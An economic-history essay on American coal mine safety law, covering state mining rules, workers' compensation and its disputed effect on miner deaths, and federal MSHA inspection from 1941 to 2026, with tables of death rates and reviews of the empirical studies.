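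James Dalrymple, who wrote that report, was the state's chief inspector. In the 1926 case *Dalrymple v. Sevcik*, he explained why he had closed a small mine. He had let small operators work since 1913, many without a fan. But their numbers had grown, and once they undercut the price of coal it became "impossible to allow them to operate without complying with the law". He also mentioned the air in the mine. The large companies gained when he acted, though nothing in his explanation shows that they asked him to.

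### Laws enforced against miners

Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia brought few prosecutions under their mining laws before 1904. Prosecutions peaked at 395 in 1910, when the three states had about 3,200 mines and 250,000 employees, and fell to zero after 1912. West Virginia prosecuted 163 people in 1910, 159 of them miners. Pennsylvania prosecuted 489 people between 1908 and 1911, of whom 392 were mine workers, 70 were foremen and fire bosses (who checked for gas), and 27 were superintendents.

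Miners greatly outnumbered their supervisors, so most defendants would have been miners even if the law had been applied evenly. In Pennsylvania, a supervisor may have been more likely than a miner to be prosecuted. But the Pennsylvania list includes no owners, and West Virginia's inspectors stopped prosecuting operators and managers once it was clear that the courts would not convict them. Ohio's law supposedly had strong penalties, but the state collected only $400 in fines in all of 1911. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, q was too close to zero for any ordinary fine to make up for it.

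Some of the rules were aimed at miners. Illinois and West Virginia banned "shooting off the solid", which meant blasting coal without first cutting a slot beneath it. Cutting the slot took hours of hacking at the seam while lying on one side, so miners liked to skip it. Blasting without the slot was more dangerous and broke the coal into smaller, less valuable pieces, so the ban protected the owner's profits as well as the miner. Miners did the extra work for no obvious extra pay, and they routinely ignored the ban.

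A safety law could reduce what an owner paid for an accident. From 1885 Pennsylvania required anthracite mines to employ foremen who held a state certificate. In 1895 the state's supreme court ruled that certification made the foreman an agent of the state, so the owner was no longer liable for the foreman's negligence. Although the law was intended to improve foremen's competence, it gave owners less reason to care about it.

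Miners also tried to shape the law in their own interest. In 1889 they persuaded Pennsylvania to let only certified men work as anthracite miners, hoping to keep out inexperienced immigrants, whom they blamed for the rising accident rate. The law did not keep the immigrants out, and in 1897 the legislature also required applicants to answer at least twelve questions in English.

### Why factories were different

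Fishback found the opposite pattern in manufacturing. States with larger factories created labour bureaus and provided for factory inspectors sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in average size, only about five workers per factory, raised the probability of providing for inspectors in a given year by roughly a quarter. Unions made no clear difference to factory inspection. These results suggest that some large manufacturers wanted inspection, perhaps to burden smaller competitors, but reformers may instead have imposed it on them. Fishback had no comparable data on the range of factory rules or the money spent enforcing them, so he could not test for the kind of resistance he had found in coal.

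Employers in Washington State supported a factory law in 1903 because they feared entirely losing the legal defence that an injured worker had accepted the risks of the job. The state's highest court had just ruled that the defence did not apply to workers who reported a hazard and were sent back to work. The new law provided for certificates stating that a workplace was safe. Some lower courts relied on these to reject injured workers' claims, but the highest court rejected this reasoning. In 1905 employers got the law changed so that machines needed only "reasonable" safeguards instead of "proper" ones, but the court later abolished the defence anyway.

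Fishback gives two reasons why coal companies resisted safety laws more than factory owners did. First, a mining law affected one industry, whose owners already had associations for dealing with unions and great influence over local courts in isolated districts. A factory law affected many industries, so its opponents were harder to organise. Second, many factory workers were women and children, whom legislators were more willing to protect, while women did not work in American coal mines.

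Enforcement was weak in factories as well. After the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, the city's building department said it had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings. The state then passed new fire rules. In 1916 the *New York Times* reported that 3,711 factories had violated the stairway rules, that owners had corrected the violations in 246 of them, and that the state had begun two prosecutions.

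### What inspection money bought

Fishback's earlier research and Mark Aldrich's both found that larger budgets for mine inspection were associated with lower accident rates. The chapter reports the direction of the effect but not its size. The correlation could overstate the benefit of inspection if states spent more when mine owners were already becoming more careful, or understate it if states spent more after a run of deaths. Two studies of factory inspection found no significant effect on deaths.

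Most of the individual mining rules that Fishback tested had no detectable effect on accidents. The three that did required foremen to visit workplaces more often, required miners to use approved explosives, and banned miners from riding on coal cars. All three at least partly controlled what miners did, which is what owners wanted from the law. These rules seem to have saved lives, which complicates the complaint that owners shaped the rules to police their workers.

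Owners could still leave out rock dusting, the practice of spreading powdered rock through a mine to make coal dust less likely to explode. It cost less than a quarter of a cent per ton of coal. Utah made it compulsory after an explosion killed 172 men, but Silverman (1927), in *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in the magazine Labor Age, counted only six states that required it. Illinois was not among them, although she reported that rock dust had saved more than a thousand men in an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, the year before.

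## Workers' compensation in American coal mines, 1903 to 1930

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation for most work injuries. Reformers expected that owners who had to pay more for accidents would run safer workplaces. Deaths from factory machinery seem to have fallen, but deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback argues that miners took less care, and that this outweighed the extra care mine owners took.

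### The three defences

In 1916 a piece of slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine and fatally injured Jim Hurd, who was helping another man move a tie for the coal-car track. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Framing the Issues*, use his death to explain the old law. His family could claim damages only by proving that negligence by his employer, the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, had caused the accident. Even then, the company could escape payment with any of three defences:

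- Assumption of risk: the worker knew of the danger when he took the job. Stonega could argue that Hurd knew about slate falls and already earned higher wages because of them.
- The fellow-servant rule: another worker caused the accident. If Hurd's workmate had failed to prop the roof, the family would have had to sue the workmate.
- Contributory negligence: the worker's own carelessness helped to cause the accident. The family would have had no claim if Hurd had failed to prop the roof of his own workplace.

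The slate fell in an entryway, where the company was responsible for the roof, so its lawyers thought a court would probably find it negligent. Hurd's brother demanded $8,000, and the family settled for $2,500. In other cases, when the lawyers thought the company was not to blame, it paid one or two hundred dollars or nothing.

The legal scholars Richard Posner and William Landes defend these rules as a way to get each person to take the precautions he can take most cheaply. A miner has a reason to prop the roof of his own workplace if he cannot collect damages when it falls, and a reason to report a workmate's carelessness if he cannot collect for the injuries it causes him. But few cases reached a judge who could apply the rules. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) reports that Minnesota families and employers settled 89 per cent of fatal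 cases out of court. A lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the company.

In surveys from several states, the families of men who died at work received an average of about 56 per cent of a year's earnings from the employer, counting those who received nothing. In a 1909 sample of 112 families in the Illinois coalfields, 68 per cent received nothing, and the average was 30 per cent of a year's earnings. A dead man's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. Owners did pay something for danger in advance, through wages about 14 per cent higher for work inside a mine than for work outside it that required similar skill.

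### What compensation paid

Under the new laws, a family essentially had to show only that the accident happened at work. Many states copied New Jersey, which in 1911 gave a widow with two children 45 per cent of her husband's wage for 300 weeks, within fixed limits, and $100 for the funeral. For a man on the average wage, the weekly payments were together worth $1,840 at the time of his death, about two and a half years' earnings.

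The death benefit in most states was worth between two and eight years' earnings. The table gives figures for some coal states, taken from the *Appendixes* to Fishback and Kantor's book (2000). The figures are for a worker who earned the national average manufacturing wage.

| State | First year of the law | Death benefit, in years of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 1913 | 5.0 |
| Kentucky | 1916 | 3.8 |
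| Ohio | 1912 | 3.6 |
| Illinois | 1912 | 3.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 1916 | 2.7 |
| Alabama | 1920 | 2.2 |
| Virginia | 1919 | 2.0 |
| Oklahoma | 1915 | None |

West Virginia's figure is high because the state paid widows for life or until they remarried, and the calculation assumes thirty years of payments. Oklahoma's law did not cover deaths. Silverman reported that the families of 91 people killed in an Oklahoma coal mine explosion in January 1926 could collect nothing under it.

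Hurd's family would have gained little from the Virginia law. They received $2,500, and the law would have paid them at most $10 a week for 300 weeks plus $100 for the funeral, a total worth about $2,700 in 1919. The law did much more for families with a weak legal claim. The cost of all injuries together rose less steeply than the cost of a death. Stonega's spending on injured workers and their families rose from 97 cents per $100 of payroll in 1916–18 to $1.70 in 1919–23.

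### Deaths in coal mines, factories and railways

*The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) brings together studies of how fatal accidents changed after the switch. In his own study, Fishback compared death rates under different laws in the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. He controlled for each state's mining regulations, the price of coal, the use of coal-cutting machines, the number of days mines were open, and strikes.

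He also looked at employers' liability laws, which many states passed before they adopted compensation. These laws limited the three defences but still required the worker to prove negligence. They were associated with a coal death rate about 20 per cent higher, and compensation with one about 28 per cent higher. In American soft-coal mines, 3.53 of every 1,000 workers were killed each year in 1900–04, so a 28 per cent increase would be about one more death a year for every 1,000 miners.

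David Buffum put together a slightly different sample of coal mines and also found increases. He and James Chelius studied other industries too.

| Study | Accidents | With employers' liability laws | With workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishback | Coal mining deaths | 20% higher | 28% higher |
| Buffum | Coal mining deaths | 25% higher | 19% higher |
| Chelius | Machinery deaths | Lower | Lower |
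| Buffum, re-analysing Chelius's data | Machinery deaths | Not given | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Buffum | Railway accidents | Lower | Not applicable |

The two coal studies agree that deaths rose but disagree about which kind of law went with the larger increase.

The evidence from factories is weaker. Chelius used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 per cent of which happened in workplaces. He divided each state's count by its whole labour force, including the many workers who did not work near machines, and found that the death rate fell under workers' compensation. Buffum found the same fall when he added more control variables to Chelius's method. When he also changed the method, the fall was smaller and he could not rule out that compensation had no effect.

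Railway workers came under a federal liability law instead of state compensation. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* estimates that the law raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Buffum found that railway accident rates fell.

Pennsylvania's accident counts fit the contrast between coal and manufacturing. Silverman reported that accidents in the state's metal industry fell from 95,956 in 1916, when workers' compensation began in Pennsylvania, to 47,488 in 1924, while coal mine accidents rose from 52,537 to 54,449. These figures are not rates. She also gave the same coal total for 1916 and 1923, so one of those may be a mistake.

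### Why miners might have taken less care

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Employers knew about the problem and fought to keep benefits at or below two thirds of wages. Fishback and Kantor argue that the problem was especially bad in coal mines because of the way miners worked.

Owners paid miners by the ton for digging and loading coal, so a miner who stopped to set a roof prop lost loading time. Roof falls often caught men who were trying to fill one more car before setting a prop. Before workers' compensation, a miner hurt this way could expect little or nothing, because the company would blame his own negligence. Workers' compensation paid him even if he had been negligent, so he stood to lose less money if hurrying got him hurt.

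Workers' compensation gave mine owners more reason to stop miners from taking risks, but close supervision was expensive. American miners worked in separate rooms with pillars of coal between them. A mine foreman might have to walk all day to see sixty men, whereas a factory foreman could see sixty in about two hours, or watch the whole floor from a catwalk. Factory owners could also fit a machine with a permanent guard, while the roof in each mine room changed as the digging advanced. Fishback and Kantor argue that mine owners found it cheaper to pay for the extra injuries than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

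Compensation could have encouraged miners to take risks that sometimes killed them, even though a miner who died could not use the money himself. Only one mining accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal, and the same roof fall could bruise a man or kill him, so a miner who took a chance would usually have been thinking of an injury he could survive.

A made-up example shows how a law can make the owner more careful and the mine more dangerous. Suppose roof falls in one room cause an expected loss of $10 a week if nobody takes precautions. The miner can prop the roof promptly, which costs him $3 a week in lost earnings and cuts the expected loss by $7. The owner can train him to recognise a bad roof, which costs $1 a week and cuts the expected loss by another $2. Supervising the miner closely enough to make him set his props would cost the owner $9 a week.

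| | Miner bears the whole loss | Owner pays two thirds of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| What propping saves the miner | $7, so he props the roof | $2.33, so he does not |
| What training saves the owner | Nothing, so he does not train | $1.33, so he trains |
| What supervision saves the owner | Nothing, so he does not supervise | $4.67, so he does not supervise |
| Total spent on care | $3 | $1 |
| Remaining expected loss | $3 | $8 |

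If supervision cost $4 instead of $9, the owner would pay for it, and the expected loss would fall to $1. A factory owner is closer to this position. Liability therefore improves safety when the person liable can prevent the harm for less than he would save in payments. If he cannot, and the victim could easily have prevented it, shifting the cost away from the victim can make accidents more common.

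The miner in the example stops propping only if compensation covers more than about 57 per cent of his loss. Injured men received at most two thirds of their wages, and only after a waiting period of three days to two weeks. For deaths, most states replaced a much smaller part of the lost income. The law could therefore have changed a miner's decision only when it was already close. Injured miners were also sometimes paid before the law, as Stonega paid about half of the men its lawyers thought it owed nothing.

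### Who bore the cost

Compensation paid through an insurer gives a mine owner a reason to prevent accidents only if fewer accidents lower his premium. Experience rating does this by basing a firm's premium on its own accident record. State funds and private insurers reviewed coal mines' records or inspected the mines against an "ideal" mine, and charged safer mines less. Stonega put more emphasis on safety after Virginia's compensation law took effect. To qualify for lower premiums, mining companies formed first-aid teams and trained their workers.

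Insurers were better at setting rates for whole industries than for individual firms. Aldrich writes that small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident record. In his view, higher accident costs started the long decline in American work injuries, but underground coal mining improved only modestly because safety was expensive there and many firms were too small to see much return from it. Aldrich therefore places the problem with the owners' incentives, while Fishback places it with the miners'. Weak incentives for owners would explain why deaths failed to fall, but not a rise of 28 per cent.

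Owners also recovered much of the cost from wages. Fishback and Kantor studied pay for ten mining jobs in 23 states between 1911 and 1922. They found that hourly earnings were 2.16 per cent lower where a compensation law was in effect, after allowing for coal prices, strikes, union strength and other influences. Hourly earnings fell by 1.72 cents for every extra cent of benefits a miner could expect. Insurers charged owners about 1.67 cents for each cent of expected benefits, so on average miners paid the full cost of the insurance through lower wages.

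Union miners may have escaped most of this wage cut. In one version of the analysis, each extra cent of benefits reduced wages by 2.68 cents for non-union miners and 0.44 cents for union miners. In another, the reduction was slightly larger for union miners, so the difference is uncertain.

Even if compensation lowers wages at every mine in a district, an owner still saves the compensation payment when he prevents a roof fall, provided that his premium reflects his own accident record. The lower wage doesn't restore the miner's reason to be careful, because he earns it whether or not he props his roof.

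### Does the coal finding hold up?

Better reporting could make deaths appear to rise when a compensation law takes effect. Injured workers had little reason to report an accident without the prospect of money, and after compensation began, reports of serious non-fatal injuries rose two- to tenfold. At Stonega, they rose from 29 to 61 per million tons of coal. Deaths were much harder to miss, and reported deaths did not jump in the places Fishback and Kantor checked, though they concede that better reporting may explain some of the increase in coal-mining deaths. It could explain all of a 28 per cent increase only if more than a fifth of deaths had previously gone unrecorded.

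The same figures also don't show the mines becoming deadlier. Stonega's deaths per ton hardly changed, and the death rate per worker in Illinois coal mines fell. Illinois averaged about 119 deaths a year between 1897 and 1906, while its workforce grew from about 34,000 to 62,000. In 1919 it had 145 deaths among roughly 87,000 workers. Fishback could still be right, because deaths could have fallen further without the law, but his result depends on how he adjusted for other changes over the period.

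In an earlier version of the study, from 1987, Fishback found that the size of the increase varied with who sold the insurance. The death rate was 23 per cent higher where a state fund had a monopoly and 20 per cent higher where a state fund competed with private insurers. The increase was smaller, and could have been due to chance, in states without a fund, which included Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Alabama and Virginia according to Fishback's list of state laws. Injured miners were compensated whoever the insurer was, so moral hazard should have appeared in those states too. Perhaps the effect was larger where benefits were more generous, as they were under the state monopolies in West Virginia and Washington.

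Illinois and Ohio passed their workers' compensation laws in 1911, West Virginia in 1913, Pennsylvania in 1915 and Alabama in 1919, so no single national event could have raised deaths in each state just as it passed its law. But most of the laws came within a decade that included the wartime boom, and Aldrich notes that accidents increased when mines worked at full capacity and hired many new men. Fishback allowed for coal prices and days worked, which should account for some of the boom's effect.

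States may also have passed the laws because work was becoming more dangerous. *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930* lists rising accident risk among the changes that led to compensation. The soft-coal death rate per worker had already risen 40 per cent between 1890–94 and 1900–04. If the states where danger was growing fastest acted first, a comparison of states would make the law appear to have caused the rise in danger that prompted it.

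The effect of employers' liability laws adds to this doubt. If moral hazard explained the increase in deaths, these laws should have had a smaller effect than compensation. A miner hurt by a roof fall in his own room still had to prove that the company was negligent, so he could expect far less under them. Yet Fishback found almost as large an increase in deaths with liability laws as with compensation, and Buffum found a larger one.

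In *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining*, Boal (2018) used records from about 500 mines and found that deaths rose by about 5 per cent when miners worked 10 per cent faster. On that estimate, miners would have had to work more than 60 per cent faster to raise deaths by 28 per cent, which is hard to believe because they were already paid piece rates. Moral hazard could still have contributed, since a shortcut such as skipping a prop may save only a few minutes but add a great deal of danger. Miners would then have gained little extra coal for the extra risk.

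Simple comparisons of states that passed laws in different years can mislead, because early adopters later serve as the comparison for late adopters, even though the early laws may still be changing behaviour. Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, used newer methods that deal with this problem. They examined nine kinds of change to state compensation laws since the late 1990s, checked whether injuries had followed similar trends beforehand, and found no detectable effect on deaths or injuries. They could generally rule out changes much larger than single-digit percentages. Many earlier studies using older methods had found moral hazard.

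Nobody appears to have applied these methods to the coal data from 1903 to 1930. The modern result does not settle the coal question, because most of the recent reforms trimmed an existing benefit, while the original laws multiplied the payment for a death several times over. The modern result also combines the responses of firms and workers, so a total of zero could mean that one group took more care and the other took less. Still, the old estimate of 28 per cent deserves less confidence than such a precise figure suggests until someone retests it with these methods.

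### Were miners worse off?

Fishback and Kantor are certain that the rise in deaths did not leave coal miners worse off. They argue that miners took less care only because they preferred the higher earnings from working faster, and that miners had better protection if they were hurt. The second argument is stronger. Miners had found accident insurance hard to buy. In 1919 the insurer Aetna limited some coal miners to $250 of cover for accidental death, while a physician could buy $10,000. In a survey of 7,475 working-class families in 1917–19, families saved less where accident benefits were higher, which suggests that they had been saving because they could not buy enough insurance. However, the survey covered industrial cities, so it probably included few mining families.

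The claim about higher earnings is harder to accept. Fishback and Kantor's own figures show that compensation was associated with lower hourly earnings in coal mining, so any gain from working faster was smaller than the wage cut. They also assume that each miner's choice affected only himself. A miner who left a roof unpropped could kill his workmate, and if he himself died, his wife and children lost most of his future wages. Compensation helped them after an accident, but they had no say in whether he set the prop.

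## Federal mine inspection in the United States since 1941

In 1907 accidents killed 3,242 people in American coal mines, more than in any other year of the twentieth century. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines, which studied explosions and other hazards but had no power to inspect a mine. Over the following decades Congress gave federal inspectors the power to enter mines, close them and fine their owners. A 1969 law made fines compulsory, and deaths per miner fell by half within a few years. Economists disagree about how much of that fall the inspectors caused.

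### How inspectors gained their powers

In January 1940 an explosion killed 91 men at Bartley, West Virginia. The next year Congress allowed federal inspectors to enter coal mines, but owners could ignore their recommendations. The government had more control in 1946 and 1947, when it seized the unionised mines and ran them under a federal safety code. The union kept the code in its contracts after the owners got their mines back. Congress also adopted safety standards in 1947, but provided no means of enforcing them and let them expire after a year.

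Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act in 1952, after an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 men in December 1951. The Act required inspectors to order miners out of any section in imminent danger of an explosion, a fire, a flood or an accident to the cars and hoists that carried them. Roof falls were not on the list, although the Act required owners to support the roof. For other violations the inspector set a deadline, and he could close the section if the owner missed it. An owner who defied a closure order faced a fine of up to $2,000, as did a miner who stayed in the closed section. Breaking a safety rule carried no fine, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the present federal inspectorate. The Act also exempted mines with fewer than 15 men underground. Congress ended that exemption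 in 1966, after several failed attempts and without a particular disaster to prompt it.

In November 1968 an explosion killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia, in a mine that the 1952 Act already covered. A strike over black lung added to the pressure on Congress, which passed a much stronger law in 1969. It required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine. Every violation now carried a fine of up to $10,000, and an owner who broke the rules wilfully could go to prison. If an inspector closed a section, the owner had to pay the idle miners for at least the rest of the shift. The Act also set the first federal limit on coal dust in the air.

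The Bureau of Mines belonged to the Interior Department, which was also responsible for developing the country's minerals. In 1973 the department moved enforcement to a separate agency within it to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 1972 a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 people, and in 1976 two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26. The Mine Act of 1977 then put coal and other mines under one law, moved the inspectors to the Labor Department and renamed their agency MSHA. It also created an independent commission to hear owners' appeals.

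### Death rates before and after each law

MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists the number of miners and deaths each year. The table below uses those figures to compare the five years before each law with the five years after, leaving out the year the law took effect. It omits the 1966 law because the next one came so soon.

| Law | Main change | Deaths per 10,000 miners before | Deaths per 10,000 miners after |
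|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Right to enter mines | 22.7 | 26.4 |
| 1952 | Closure for some dangers | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| 1969 | Frequent inspections and compulsory fines | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 1977 | Move to the Labor Department | 6.9 | 5.2 |

The 1969 law was the only one followed soon after by a large drop in the rate. MSHA's figures count office workers as miners from 1973, which makes the later rates look lower, but the rate had already dropped to 11.1 in 1971–72, before that change.

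A comparison like this ignores any trend that was already under way. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, dealt with that problem by using an interrupted time series. The method fits a trend to the death rates before a law and tests whether the later rates depart from it. For a single law, the equation in its simplest form is

death rate = a + b × year + c × L + d × L × (years since the law)

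L is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The old trend is b, the sudden change when the law begins is c, and the change in slope is d. If c or d is negative and too large to be due to chance, deaths fell below what the old trend predicted. With several laws, each gets its own terms.

Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly lowered the death rate, but the 1952 law did not. They connect a law's success with its place in the sequence of laws, its provisions, how well the government enforces it, whom it covers and what it aims to do. The 1952 Act was weak on most of these. It came second, exempted most mines, set no fines for unsafe conditions, and aimed chiefly at preventing disasters, which the Bureau of Mines defined as accidents that killed five or more men.

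The result for 1941 is harder to believe, because inspectors could only give advice and deaths per miner rose over the next five years. Miners worked more days during the war, so deaths per hour would have risen less, or fallen. But the rate per miner did not drop until 1947–51, after the federal safety code had become part of union contracts. Under this method, any improvement that began after the 1941 law counts as an effect of the law, whatever the cause.

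### Large mines, small mines and the 1952 Act

The 1952 Act exempted small mines, which allows a better test of its effect. If inspection worked, large mines should have become safer relative to small ones. Henderson's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (1976), found no sign of this. Before the Act, the death rate per hour in mines with 25 or more men was 36 per cent of the rate in mines with fewer than ten. Afterwards it was 47 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Measured per ton, the ratio stayed at 30 per cent.

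The Act could not have saved many lives even if it had worked perfectly. Henderson reckons it was aimed mainly at explosions and electrical accidents, which caused only about one death in six.

He also found that exempt mines grew from 63 to 82 per cent of all underground mines, and he concludes that owners were avoiding the law. But an owner needed to cut his workforce only to 14 men to be exempt, and the growth was greatest in mines with one to four men. Avoidance therefore probably explains only part of the shift.

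Henderson is more favourable to the 1966 law. Using figures from 1950 to 1965 and allowing for coal output, he predicted between 36 and 48 deaths a year in mines with fewer than ten men for 1967–69. The actual numbers were between 16 and 25. The difference falls just short of statistical significance in all three years, but he accepts it as a real saving of about 20 lives a year. He still doubts that the law was worth its cost, because about 2,500 small mines closed. That judgement depends on the value he assigns to each life saved, $176,000 in 1967 dollars.

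Most of the mines that closed were non-union. Henderson argues that the miners' union and the large unionised companies supported the laws of 1966 and 1969 to get rid of these competitors. Fishback looked for the same strategy of burdening rivals in the state laws. If Henderson is right about both the motive and the deaths, a law that large firms wanted for selfish reasons also made small mines safer.

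### Deaths per hour and deaths per ton after 1969

Whether the 1969 Act appears to have saved lives depends partly on how one measures the death rate. Henderson projected the 1940–69 trends for underground soft-coal mines forward and compared the projections with what happened.

| Year | Deaths per million hours: predicted | Actual | Deaths per million tons: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
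| 1970 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1971 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1972 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1973 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

By 1973 the hourly rate was less than half of what the trend predicted, a gap too large to be chance. Deaths per ton were 19 per cent below their trend, which was just within the range of chance. Henderson relied on deaths per ton and concluded that the Act had no effect on fatal accidents.

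He gives a good reason for distrusting the hourly death rate. Suppose the law makes miners spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on safety tasks that involve no danger. If the rate was one death per million hours, it falls to 0.75, even though cutting coal is as dangerous as before. The death rate per ton does not fall, because the miners produce less coal as well as suffering fewer deaths.

But deaths per ton also depend on productivity. Between 1953 and 1969, machinery raised an underground miner's daily output by about half a ton each year. Deaths per ton fell by about 5 per cent a year over the longer period that Henderson used, while deaths per hour fell by only about 1 per cent. His prediction assumes that deaths per ton would have kept falling as fast without the Act, which would have been difficult unless productivity had also kept rising.

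Productivity instead fell from 13.72 tons per worker a day in 1970 to 8.50 in 1976. George Neumann and Jon Nelson attributed only about a third of that drop to the Act in a 1982 study, according to a magazine article on the Cato Institute's website. If the rest of the drop would have happened anyway, deaths per ton should have risen above the old trend without the Act. They were below it by 1973, which is some evidence that mining had become safer.

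The same figures make it unlikely that mechanisation explains the improvement. Machines spread throughout the 1950s and 1960s without much reducing the hourly death rate, which then fell sharply while productivity was declining. The shift to safer surface mines doesn't explain the improvement either, because Henderson's figures cover only underground mines. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, also looked at underground miners and found no decline in death rates from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980.

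### How many lives, and was it the fines?

If the death rate of 1965–69 had continued, about 388 coal miners would have died in 1976, about 247 more than the 141 who did. Neumann and Nelson attribute only a small part of this difference to the Act. After adjusting for wages, the cost of accidents to firms and changes in technology, they estimate that it directly prevented 16 deaths that year, and that the closure of small mines prevented four more. The comparison is rough because their study covers only underground mines.

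The estimate that adjusts for technology may be too low if owners bought safer equipment because the Act required it, since the adjustment would then remove part of the Act's effect. The study also describes the fall in deaths as "imprecisely determined". The simple comparison probably overstates the Act's effect. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accidents fall at mines in the same state after a disaster, so the Farmington disaster alone might have made some owners more careful. The disaster is less likely to have kept death rates down across the country for a decade.

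Neumann and Nelson also found that the rate of non-fatal accidents rose by about 25 per cent. Better reporting explains some of the increase, but the rate still rose when they left out the least serious injuries.

*Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspectors reduced deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. The number of federal inspectors rose from 327 in 1970 to 1,521 in 1972, about half of them health specialists.

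The fines were weak partly because owners seldom paid them in full. Henderson cites a union journal's report that the government assessed $44.4 million in fines between 1970 and May 1974 and settled for about $7 million, or 16%. Closure orders were harder to negotiate away. They stopped production at once, and owners still had to pay the miners. This may be why inspectors made a difference when fines did not, though the study's result does not prove it. Because so little was collected, the failure of these fines is also weak evidence of what larger ones, collected in full, would have done.

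### The case against federal inspection

A 2002 paper from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that no reliable evidence shows the 1977 Act made mines safer. It suggests repealing the Act, on the grounds that miners demand higher pay for dangerous work, so owners can save money by reducing the danger. It also argues that federal rules make miners less vigilant and may have slowed a long decline in accidents.

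Coal mining deaths fell from 139 in 1977 to 38 in 2000, but the number of miners also fell by more than half. At the 1977 death rate, the smaller workforce of 2000 would have had about 63 deaths, so roughly three quarters of the decline came from having fewer miners. The death rate per miner fell faster in the seven years before the 1977 Act than in the 23 years after it.

However, the 1977 Act mostly kept the powers over coal mines that inspectors had held since 1969, so its small effect on coal deaths does not show that those powers were useless. The argument about wages also fits the 1970s badly. If danger pay worked as the paper assumes, wages should have fallen as each hour underground became safer, other things being equal. Henderson was puzzled that wages had not fallen, and thought the 1969 Act had strengthened the union.

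Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, present more serious evidence against MSHA. They object that earlier studies, including Lewis-Beck and Alford's, credited the law with changes in the trend without measuring what inspectors did. They used quarterly records from individual underground mines to test whether injuries fell when MSHA issued more closure orders and penalties in a mine's district. They ran more than 200 versions of the analysis, and only one showed a clear reduction.

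They then used that most favourable result to ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. They estimated that moving a quarter of MSHA's enforcement budget to measures such as heart disease screening and defibrillators would add almost 700,000 years of life. About 71,000 people worked in coal mining in 2000, so this would be nearly ten years each. Either most of the benefit would go to people outside coal mining, or the estimate is far too high.

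The 200 regressions are harder to dismiss, but they address a narrower question than the one Cato raises. The law already required quarterly inspections of every underground mine, so Kniesner and Leeth could compare only heavier and somewhat lighter enforcement. Extra penalties may add little once inspectors visit regularly and can close a mine, but the data don't show what owners would do if inspections stopped.

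Weeks and Fox studied the early 1980s, when the government loosened the rules and employed fewer inspectors, and found that deaths increased. MSHA's figures for all coal mines show that deaths rose from 5.3 per 10,000 miners in 1980 to 6.1 in 1981, but fell to 3.5 by 1983. Because the increase was so brief, it is weak evidence that the looser rules and reduced inspection caused more deaths.

### MSHA in 2025 and 2026

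Eight of 62,246 miners died in American coal mines in 2025, down from ten in 2024. The lowest annual total since 1900 was five, in 2020. Over the five years to 2025 the death rate averaged 1.5 per 10,000 miners, less than a tenth of the rate in the late 1960s. Deaths in other kinds of mine rose from 18 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025*.

MSHA still has to inspect every underground mine four times a year, but it lost half of its coal enforcement staff over the past decade, according to a law centre's count reported by the Associated Press (2025). Most of that loss matched the decline of the industry, since the number of coal miners fell by about two fifths over roughly the same period. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) shows that inspectors spent an average of 224 hours at each coal mine in the 2025 fiscal year, down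 from 242 in 2019 but more than in 2021.

In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, listed the leases of at least 33 MSHA field offices for termination. Appalachian Citizens’ Law Center's *Higher Toxic Dust Exposure, Workplace Injury, and Fatality Rates Likely* (2025) found that staff at these offices had made about 17,000 inspections since the start of 2024. The Labor Department confirmed in May that MSHA would keep the offices, as Safety+Health's *MSHA offices spared from closure* reported.

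The staff who left will be harder to replace. A union official told VPM (2025) that about 120 employees, some 7 per cent of the full-time workforce, had accepted an offer to resign. Training a new inspector takes three to five years, according to Bloomberg Government. MSHA has asked Congress for nearly 10 per cent less money for the 2027 fiscal year, and for 1,590 posts instead of 1,635. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency plans to maintain its regular inspections and wants AI tools for its inspectors.

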